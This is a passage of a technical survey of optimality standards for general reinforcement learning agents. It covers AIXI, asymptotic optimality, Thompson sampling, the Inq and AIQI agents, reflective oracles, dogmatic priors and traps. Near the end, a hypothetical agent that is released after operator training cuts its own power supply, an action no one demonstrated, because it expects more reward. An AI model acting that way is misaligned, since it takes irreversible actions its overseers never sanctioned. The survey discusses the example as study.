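In Leike's version of the proof, the agent can stay or leave. Staying earns a reward of ½. If the agent leaves at step t, it gets zero reward for a while, whatever it does, and then returns to the same choice. The zeros last long enough to cover all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving at step 1,000 means 66 steps without reward.

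Suppose AIXI gives this environment a weight of 0.01. Because the environment is deterministic and always matches the history, its weight never falls below 0.01. AIXI could always stay, which would earn ½ in this environment, so its expected value under the mixture is at least 0.005 whenever it has the choice. But if it leaves at some step after the thousandth, its true value is at most 0.001. By on-policy convergence, its expected value must approach its true value, so it must eventually stop leaving to explore.

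Another environment is identical until AIXI has left for the last time, but from then on leaving leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI keeps staying and earns ½ at each step when it could earn 1, so the average gap tends to ½. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further is not worth the expected loss of reward.

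For every tolerance below ½, any deterministic policy fails in at least one of the same two environments. If the policy leaves infinitely often in the first environment, its gap keeps returning to nearly ½. If it stops leaving, the gap stays at ½ forever in some version of the second. A policy can meet the weak standard by continuing to leave but more and more rarely, which AIXI does not do.

Orseau describes AIXI's behaviour as "still the most rational one" in the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

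### Computable agents

No computable policy P meets even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an environment that rewards every deviation from P, so the gap between the optimal value and P's value is always 1.

They left open whether a computable policy could succeed with access to random bits, though they thought this unlikely. The earlier construction against coin-tossing policies rules this out, because the gap there never falls much below ½. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) also notes that the result for computable policies extends to stochastic ones. Agents that meet these standards over all computable environments are therefore incomputable, although Leike gives a weakly asymptotically optimal one that is limit-computable.

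### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It has a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with the history. At each step k, it also has a 1/k probability of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses actions by coin toss for log k steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for about a hundred of the first million steps, so exploration hardly affects the average gap.

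The agent changes its model only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list. Suppose the optimal policy for its final model kept falling well short of the best value. Bursts would then start at infinitely many of the moments when a much better plan was available. With geometric discounting, the advantage of such a plan must appear within a fixed number of steps h. The bursts eventually become longer than h, and each one then has the same positive chance of carrying out the plan by luck. With probability 1, some burst does so and produces a result that contradicts the model, so the model was not final.

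This doesn't work for agents that look too far ahead. If the discount weights are 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks about t steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter construct environments in which a higher reward becomes available only after the agent has explored without a break from some step t to step 2t. An agent that does this infinitely often spends so much time exploring that its average gap does not vanish, while one that eventually stops may miss the reward. Leike points out that this result, like the one about the strong standard, holds only for deterministic policies.

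Tor Lattimore's later agent BayesExp acts like AIXI except during bursts of exploration, which it chooses by expected information gain. A burst starts when some plan for the agent's effective horizon, the upcoming steps that carry nearly all the remaining discount weight, has an expected gain above a threshold in information about which environment the agent is in. The agent then follows the most informative plan to the end. If it could learn 20 bits in total and the threshold were 0.1 bits, the expected number of bursts would be at most 200.

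BayesExp lowers the threshold over time, so it never permanently stops exploring while there is something left to learn. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class, including stochastic ones, if the effective horizon never shrinks and the horizon divided by the threshold grows more slowly than t. The second condition keeps the total time spent exploring negligible. BayesExp cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal, because the gap may jump whenever it starts a burst of exploration.

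### How randomness avoids the impossibility

Cohen and colleagues explain that a stochastic policy can let its probability of exploring tend to 0 and still explore infinitely often. If an agent in Orseau's first environment leaves with probability 1/t at step t, the probability that it never leaves between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 is 999/1,000,000, or about 0.1 per cent. With probability 1 the agent leaves infinitely often, so there is no last exploration after which an environment could hide a reward.

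The gap nevertheless tends to 0. At step 1,000, the agent has a probability of about 0.001 of leaving at each of the next few steps, which reduces its value by about 0.005. If it leaves, it gets nothing for a long time, but so would any other policy from that history, so the gap stays small. The gap depends on the agent's expected reward before the coin toss, and after the toss the benchmark becomes the best value attainable from the new history. The agent still loses the same reward each time it explores, and it explores infinitely often.

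A fixed schedule of this kind is not enough for every computable environment, because an agent's exploration has to depend on what there is to learn. Suppose that the first action always earns ½, while the second earns 1 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. An agent that explores by taking the second action with probability 1/t at step t has an 89 per cent chance of never taking it at a step where it earns 1.

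### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again.

In the earlier lever example, AIXI pulled the left lever forever because it gave a weight of only 0.1 to environment A, where the right lever gives more reward. A Thompson sampler with the same weights draws A one time in ten, and has a 99 per cent chance of pulling the right lever within 44 draws. Once it pulls that lever, it learns which environment it is in.

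Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap tends to 0 in every environment of any countable class. Equivalently, the probability that the gap at step t exceeds any fixed tolerance tends to 0. The agent only needs to give every environment in the class a positive weight. The theorem also covers far-sighted discounting, for which no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard.

Leike explains this informally. If the agent draws an environment where the achievable rewards are too high, it receives less than expected, and that environment loses weight. If it draws one where they are too low, it may learn nothing, because the true environment can behave the same way as long as the agent follows the policy suited to the drawn one. But the true environment always keeps some weight. When the agent draws it, or another with an equally good policy, the higher rewards reduce the weight of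 the environments where achievable rewards are too low.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent follows the wrong policy for a whole effective horizon after each bad draw, and bad draws can become rarer without ever stopping. Cohen and colleagues describe the 2016 result as weak asymptotic optimality, but the theorem concerns the expected gap, and neither property implies the other. A policy that always makes a mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, although its expected gap does not tend to 0. Conversely, if a policy acts badly throughout steps 2^k to 2^(k+1) with probability 1/k, independently for each k, its expected gap tends to 0, but its average gap almost surely does not.

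### The inquisitive agent

Cohen and colleagues found the first agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable stochastic environments, and named it Inq, for "inquisitive". Most of the time, Inq takes the action that AIXI would take with the same weights. It also considers "expeditions", which are m-step plans that maximise the information it expects to gain. For every m, it considers the expedition that could start now and those that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago.

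At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). This limit is 1/12 for a two-step expedition and 1/36 for a three-step one. The limits for all expeditions add up to 1.

Inq never commits to an expedition, but decides again at every step. It therefore completes a three-step expedition with a probability of at most about 1 in 47,000 if it chooses each step for that expedition alone. Committing would make completion more likely, but the agent would then have to finish a poor plan even when it could do better by breaking it off, and its gap from the optimal value would jump each time.

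The proof has four steps.

1. Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If some expedition remained informative forever, Inq would keep completing it with a probability that did not tend to 0, and would expect to learn an infinite amount. The expected gain from every expedition therefore tends to 0.
2. The total probability of exploring then tends to 0 as well.
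3. If even the most informative plan for m steps teaches Inq almost nothing, its predictions for the next m steps must be nearly correct under every plan, including those it doesn't follow.
4. For a large enough m, these steps contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight. The action that looks best to Inq is therefore nearly the best one.

The last step requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not look further and further ahead over time. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, but have not proved it. To make the entropy finite, they use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), with a small positive ε, instead of the usual 2^(−K(ν)).

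An approximate version was also tested in gridworlds with a single reward dispenser, with results averaged over 50 runs. On a 10-by-10 grid, it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it again matched BayesExp but did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampler often drew a world in which the dispenser was beyond its planning horizon of six steps and then moved at random, while the other two always had an incentive to visit new tiles.

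### An agent that predicts its own returns

All of these agents use hypotheses about the environment, whereas Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has hypotheses only about its own returns. Before each step, it predicts the discounted reward it will get over the next H steps for each available action, if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted return with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise chooses at random. It doesn't plan, and its exploration rate τ never changes.

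AIQI rounds returns down to multiples of 1/M, so there are finitely many values to predict. A step's return is complete only H steps later, so AIQI uses N predictors, where N is at least H, and each one handles every Nth step. Each predictor then learns only from complete returns.

For any tolerance ε, Kim and Lee give parameters that, with probability 1, eventually keep the gap at or below ε. If the discount fraction is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, it is enough to explore on one step in 1,000, round returns to thousandths, predict 66 steps ahead and use 104 predictors. One cannot expect the gap to vanish, because the agent never stops taking random actions.

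The proof first shows that AIQI learns to predict its own returns correctly, even for actions it rarely takes. Because it explores at a constant rate, every short series of actions keeps a fixed positive probability, so persistent errors about any of them would eventually show up in the data. Once its predictions are correct, AIQI nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will act later. If changing a single action wouldn't help much, either now or after any history that could arise over the next few dozen steps, then a longer plan can't help much either.

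The theorem gives no rate of convergence. With two actions and the parameters above, a particular series of 38 random choices has a probability of about 10^(−125), and the guarantee does not rule out correspondingly long waits.

AIQI also eventually comes within ε of the highest possible value in the universal mixture from the history it has reached. Since AIXI maximizes this value, AIQI does almost as well by that measure as AIXI would from the same history. But AIQI cannot always learn well from another agent's history. Given the records of a driver who crashes after every left turn, it would predict a crash after turning left, even if it could have driven on safely itself.

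### The grain of truth

Kim and Lee assume that AIQI's predictors contain a grain of truth, which means that the predictors' hypotheses include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, which in turn depend on its predictors. Including every computable hypothesis is not enough, because an agent that mixes all of them is not computable itself, so its returns may not match any of them. Using more powerful hypotheses raises the same problem.

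One solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Given a program and a number p, the oracle determines whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

Without random answers, a diagonal construction would rule out such an oracle. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

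The environment that punishes an agent for its own choices stops being a counterexample to optimality in the same way. Suppose it queries the oracle for which of two actions the agent is more likely to take, and rewards the other one. An agent that correctly predicts its next reward and picks the action with the higher prediction cannot favour either action, because the favoured one would earn nothing. The only consistent outcome is a tie, in which the agent chooses at random, the oracle answers at random, and each action earns a reward half the time. The agent earns ½ per step on average, and no other policy could earn more in that environment.

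Kim and Lee therefore let AIQI's hypotheses include everything that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can estimate, and assume that the environment belongs to this class. AIQI's policy and returns then belong to it too. They note that this works only if AIQI can break ties at random. The oracle is not computable, but Leike constructs a reflective oracle that is limit-computable.

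The same approach covers environments with other agents. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about its situation, each eventually plays a best reply to the others, to within its tolerance. Nachbar's players in Matching Pennies could not achieve this with computable deterministic strategies.

### What the standards allow and require

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors, which work like the two levers in the earlier example. Opening the left door always earns 0.5. The right door leads in world A to a room where every reward is 1, and in world B to an inescapable pit where every reward is 0. The two worlds look the same until the agent opens the right door. The discount fraction is 0.9.

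| Policy | Value from the start in A | Value from the start in B | Long-run gap in A | Long-run gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left 44 times, then right | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Only policies that open the right door meet either standard in both worlds. They meet it in B because they end up in the pit, where every policy is optimal. Randomising doesn't let an agent avoid the pit. If the agent had a positive probability of never opening the right door, its gap in A would tend to 0.5 with the same probability. To be asymptotically optimal in A, it must therefore open the right door with probability 1. It can't tell the worlds apart before opening the door, so it must do the same in B.

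The probabilities of the two worlds make no difference to either standard. If B has a probability of 99 per cent, opening the right door has an expected value of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the left. AIXI would choose the left door forever and so fail both standards in A. This supports Orseau's view that AIXI's behaviour can be rational even when it is not asymptotically optimal. The standards also do not distinguish between opening the right door at once and opening it after 44 steps or a million. Because of discounting, the pit has almost no effect on the value measured from the start if the delay is long, but the agent still gives up a value of 0.5 for an expected 0.01 when it opens the door.

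Lattimore and Hutter knew that an agent could count as optimal after putting itself in "hell", and thought this unavoidable for learning in general environments. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that "commits suicide" at the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on, whatever it does. They write that this agent is asymptotically optimal but not very useful. Aslanides adds that an agent facing uncertain traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one.

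Cohen, Hutter and Catt prove in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the true environment does not already offer rewards close to the maximum. If it did, the agent would have nothing better to look for. When this assumption holds, for any action the agent has been avoiding, some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen and rewards that action highly. To be sure of doing well in that environment, the agent has to keep trying such actions, including the ones that would destroy it.

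In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why we shouldn't judge agents by Bayesian optimality instead, since AIXI may reasonably decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. A co-author replied that a trade-off between learning and staying safe remains. A Bayesian agent chooses better than an asymptotically optimal one, but its choice is not necessarily right, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

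## Proposed standards for general agents after the negative results

An agent that maximises expected value under a universal prior may explore too little to correct that prior, while an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal explores so much that it eventually enters traps. Leike and Hutter attribute the first problem to discounting. A discounting agent must start earning reward before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, and the prior's biases persist because the agent explores too little. They end their paper by asking what a good optimality criterion for generally intelligent agents would be. The proposed answers differ mainly in what they assume about the prior, the environments or the data.

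### Optimality relative to a machine

Relativism is the view that AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine. Leike and Hutter adopt it and credit it to a 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter.

This resembles the subjective Bayesian view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On that view, a rational reasoner's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence as those rules prescribe, but the reasoner may start from any prior. The prior expresses the reasoner's assumptions, which have no absolute justification. A dogmatic prior then expresses the assumption that departing from a policy P is very dangerous, and an agent that believes this is right to follow P.

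Relativism permits any behaviour for agents with a finite lifetime, since every policy is then optimal under some universal prior. With geometric discounting and no final step, universality rules out some policies. Suppose a policy always takes action 0, and the true environment gives a reward of 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. On-policy convergence implies that the value the agent expects from its policy tends to 0. But the true environment is deterministic and agrees with the whole history, so its weight never falls below its initial weight w, and switching to action 1 has an expected value of at least w. Always taking action 0 is therefore not optimal under any universal prior, although a dogmatic prior can bring its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

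Relativism is harder to accept for agents than for predictors. Predictors with different universal priors all learn any computable sequence they are shown, but two AIXIs with different priors may act differently from the start and so never see the same data. Even if they share a history, they can disagree forever about an action that neither has tried.

A subjective prior is also supposed to be somebody's opinion, but a reference machine chosen for convenience may encode assumptions that nobody holds. A relativist can answer that designers should adopt only priors they are willing to defend. In that case, universality ensures little more than that the prior excludes no computable environment, and everything else about the prior depends on the designers' judgement.

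Sterkenburg compares the subjective view to the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, which imply that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that help in some situations and hurt in others. He notes that these results depend on the definition of success, and that a sufficiently weak definition can allow a universal method. Asymptotic optimality is such a definition, because some agents achieve it regardless of the weights in their priors.

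### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were clearly the natural choice, there would be a single AIXI and a single intelligence score. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to find natural machines by asking how easily universal machines can simulate one another. A compiler is a prefix that makes one machine imitate another. A random walk among the machines could be more likely to move from V to W if V has a short compiler for W. It would then rarely visit a contrived machine that others need a long compiler to imitate.

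Müller looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that stays the same after each step of the walk. Such a distribution would have weighted every machine without favouring any in advance, but he found that none exists.

A symmetry explains why. For any universal machine V and any number n, let Vₙ be the machine that runs V and flips the nth bit of its output. Vₙ is universal too. A compiler that makes V imitate W also makes Vₙ imitate Wₙ, so the walk moves among the flipped machines with the same probabilities as among the originals. Because the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it has at most one stationary distribution, and by symmetry that distribution would have to give V and Vₙ the same probability. But V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on are all different machines, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, so no stationary distribution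 exists. We therefore cannot use compiler lengths alone to identify which machine prints its output unaltered.

The more modest test discussed earlier accepts a machine only if it and some reference machine U have short compilers for each other. This moves the problem to the choice of U. The test is also symmetric, so a group of strange machines that have short compilers for one another would pass it as easily as a group of ordinary ones.

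One can also require the prior to be symmetric. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Joel Veness from 2013 to choose a prior under which a policy that acts at random scores one half. One way to do this is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. A random policy acts the same way in both, so its two values add up to 1. (This assumes that the environments never stop responding and that the weights add up to 1.)

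Any other policy that ignores its rewards also scores one half, including one that does nothing. A policy that scores above one half must therefore be responding to its rewards.

Symmetry weakens simple threats, because the mirror image of an environment that punishes departures from P is one that rewards them. But some threats stay the same when rewards are inverted. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, and an environment behaves like a symmetric universal mixture as long as the agent follows P. If the agent departs from P after the first step, every later reward is the opposite of the first one. Inverting all the rewards leaves this rule unchanged, so a symmetric prior can give the environment most of its weight. An agent whose first reward is 1 then faces the same threat as under an ordinary dogmatic prior.

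### Classes in which mistakes can be repaired

One can restrict the class of environments until the weights hardly matter, instead of looking for the right weights. Hutter's 2002 paper on Pareto optimality also contains a theorem of this kind, for agents that maximise their average reward over a lifetime of m steps. A policy, which may depend on m, is self-optimising in a class if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the policy that maximises value in a mixture over the class.

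The proof is short. Let d(ν) be the amount by which some self-optimising policy falls short of the best average reward in environment ν. The mixture's policy has at least as high a weighted average reward, so its weighted shortfall is at most Σ w(ν) d(ν). Its shortfall in any single environment cannot be negative, so in the true environment μ it is at most

(1/w(μ)) Σ w(ν) d(ν),

which tends to 0 as m grows. If μ has a weight of 0.01 and the sum is 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.01. A low weight for the true environment delays success but cannot prevent it.

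Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising there. The two heaven-or-hell environments are enough to show this, because any policy's shortfalls in them add up to 1 however long the agent runs.

Self-optimising policies exist for ergodic decision processes, which have no traps, but the agent must look far enough ahead for the expected gains from exploring to outweigh the reward lost. For example, suppose the left lever always earns 0.5. In environment A, the right lever always earns 1, while in B, pulling it leads to 100 steps without reward, after which everything is as before. The agent gives A a probability of 0.1.

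With a discount fraction of 0.9, the right lever is worth about 0.1, so the agent stays with the left one forever. If the agent acts for 10,000 steps and values them equally, trying the right lever gains about 5,000 points in A and loses about 50 in B. The expected gain is about 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 50 = 455 points, so the agent tries the right lever.

For these processes there are also guarantees that hold after a finite time. Regret in this setting is the difference between the reward the agent collects and the reward the optimal policy would have collected. Leike cites a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues, which, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

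d S √(A t)

after t steps in a process with S states and A actions. The diameter d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With 20 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the expression equals 400√t. Per step, it falls below 0.1 after 16 million steps. If there is a trap, no policy can get from the trap to the other states, so d is infinite and the bound says nothing.

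Leike also cites a bound on the number of steps at which a learning algorithm's policy is worse than the best one by more than a chosen tolerance. The bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

Daniil Ryabko and Hutter studied countable classes of environments that need not have observable states, and in which rewards and observations may depend on the whole history. Roughly, they require that whatever the agent did in its first k steps, some policy can still match the best rewards from then on, apart from a loss that is small compared with k. This would allow a mistake at step k to lead to √k steps without reward (1,000 steps for a mistake at step one million), but not to k steps without reward.

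Leike uses a similar recoverability assumption to connect asymptotic optimality with regret. Without it, an asymptotically optimal agent can still lose a fixed amount at every step compared with an agent that avoided an early mistake. In the earlier example with two doors, no policy can do better than the agent once it has fallen into the pit, but its regret grows by 0.5 per step because always opening the left door would have kept earning that much. If the agent can recover from mistakes, this cannot happen, and Leike proves that Thompson sampling's regret then grows more slowly than the number of steps.

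Restricting the class of environments means that the standard no longer covers every computable world. An agent whose class contains only recoverable environments gives probability zero to permanent damage, so no evidence can lead it to conclude that exploring a cliff could cause such damage. The assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts after every loss, but not for a robot that can break.

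### A learning phase before the agent acts freely

Another approach keeps the broad class of environments and supplies the agent with better data. *Agents with Cartesian childhood and physicalist adulthood*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this for a measure of the intelligence of programs running on physical hardware. The measure has the same weakness as Legg-Hutter intelligence. In the post's example, the prior gives a high probability to a universe inhabited by creatures that hand out huge rewards when they see a robot whose code is all zeros, and eat every other robot. Under this prior, the program of zeros counts as the most intelligent.

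The proposed remedy divides the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. The child receives the same inputs as the adult but cannot act. It uses its observations to write a program, and a human operator chooses when this program is loaded into the adult. Until then, the adult can run a demonstration program that explores by using its outputs in various ways. The post also says it would be valuable to prove in what sense the new measure depends only weakly on the choice of machine.

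A simpler version for AIXI lets an operator choose all its actions for a while. AIXI can learn from this period because it updates its weight on each environment by how probable that environment made the observations and rewards, given the actions, regardless of who chose the actions.

Under the dogmatic prior for the policy P of always pulling the first arm of a bandit, no number of first-arm pulls would weaken the threat, whether the operator forces them or only watches an agent that follows P. A single reward after a forced pull of the second arm would remove the threat. If that arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the operator will usually need only one pull.

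A threat that begins later is harder to remove. Suppose an environment behaves like the ordinary mixture for the first T steps, whatever the agent does, and then punishes any departure from P. Training that ends before step T provides no evidence against it. T can be a billion and still have a very short description, so the delay adds few bits to the environment's program. For every fixed length of training, there is therefore a universal prior that the training does not correct, so there can be no theorem that one length is enough for all universal priors.

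A thorough operator would also need a lot of time. Performing each of the 2^20 possible series of 20 binary actions once takes about 21 million steps. Even this would not reveal consequences that depend on what happened before a series began.

There are also actions that no sensible operator would demonstrate. Suppose an agent earns 0.4 per step and gives equal weight to two environments that differ only in what happens if it cuts its own power supply. Cutting the power makes every later reward 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The operator never cuts the power, so the weights stay equal throughout training. Once the agent is free to act, it cuts the power, because the expected reward of doing so is 0.5 per step, more than the 0.4 it earns now.

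One could defend the learning phase by saying that it has to correct only reasonable priors. This defense requires a criterion for which priors are reasonable, and finding one is close to the problem of finding a natural machine.

The proposal is more convincing as a way of passing on knowledge. The post's author observes that a new agent's prior may contain too little information to prevent early irreversible mistakes, and that building in everything people know might be very difficult. Training data can supply some of this knowledge at no risk to the agent, which can learn to avoid pits, for example, by watching another robot fall into one. This protects the agent only from traps that the training reveals.

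### Rational choice with optimism

Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 article *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* combines axioms of rational choice with limits on the number of errors an agent makes. The usual axioms lead to an agent that maximises expected value under some prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior satisfies them, so they are not a sufficient standard. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms also allow optimism, in which an agent considers several hypotheses separately and acts on the one with the highest expected reward.

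Leike and Hutter mention optimism as a possible remedy for bad priors, and it works against the dogmatic prior. AIXI follows P because it averages over the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture. An optimistic agent that treats the two as separate hypotheses can evaluate a departure from P using the ordinary mixture alone, under which the departure may be worth nearly 1, so the threat of punishment doesn't influence the agent.

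For a finite class of deterministic environments, we can calculate how many errors an optimistic agent can make. Such an agent plans using the most favourable environment consistent with its history. The history never rules out the true environment, so the value the agent predicts is at least the best value attainable. If the predicted observations and rewards arrive for the next H steps, the agent's actual value falls short of the prediction by at most the share of the discount weight beyond those steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this share is below 0.01 after 44 steps.

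The agent can therefore be more than 0.01 below the best value only during the 44 steps up to a broken promise. Each broken promise rules out at least one environment, so with 1,000 environments in the class, there are at most 999 broken promises and 999 × 44 = 43,956 such steps, however long the agent runs. This bound does not depend on prior weights.

The argument fails for the class of all computable environments. For any history, some environment in the class is consistent with it and would give a reward of 1 forever for an action the agent has not yet tried. Ruling out one such environment leaves infinitely many others. Sunehag and Hutter therefore add a separate rule for which hypotheses the agent considers, and the guarantees depend on this rule and on whether the class is finite or countable, deterministic or stochastic.

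Optimism also leads agents into traps. Faced with the two doors, an optimistic agent opens the right-hand one at once because in world A it leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent does this even if world B, where the same door leads to the pit, has a probability of 99 per cent. The error bound still holds, since no policy can do better from inside the pit. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can satisfy such bounds while doing things it obviously should not, and that no agent can guarantee good performance in fully general settings.

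An agent can be more careful if its hypotheses are priors. Suppose it considers several priors, and all of them assign the pit a probability of at least 99 per cent. The right door is then worth at most 0.01 even under the most favourable prior, so the agent chooses the left door. This agent is an ordinary Bayesian if it has only one prior, and a pure optimist if every environment is a separate hypothesis. The designer now has to choose a set of priors instead of a single one, and that choice determines how cautious the agent is.

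### The standards compared

In 2015, Leike and Hutter compared the available standards and found that only weak asymptotic optimality was both possible and non-trivial for the class of all computable environments. They listed the strong version as impossible because of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, but the randomised agent Inq later achieved it.

In the table, a standard tolerates traps if an agent can meet it while avoiding a trap that the agent's evidence and prior make likely.

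| Standard | Attainable? | Excludes any policy? | Depends on the machine? | Tolerates traps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality over all computable environments | Yes, by every policy | No | No | Yes, but gives no guidance |
| Highest value on a chosen machine | Yes, by AIXI; computable policies can come close | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the prior gives the danger enough weight |
| Highest value on a natural machine | Unknown, since nobody has identified such a machine | It would | It would not | As above |
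| Self-optimising in a class where mistakes can be repaired | Yes, for suitable classes | Yes | Only in how long learning takes | No, the class excludes them |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Yes, but not by a computable policy | Yes | No | No |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Yes, by a randomised policy if the horizon is bounded | Yes | No | No |
| Good performance after a learning phase | For some priors; no fixed length is enough for all | Yes | Yes | Only those that the training reveals |
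| Few errors through optimism | Yes, for finite deterministic classes | Yes | No, but depends on the chosen hypotheses | Not if any remaining hypothesis promises enough reward |
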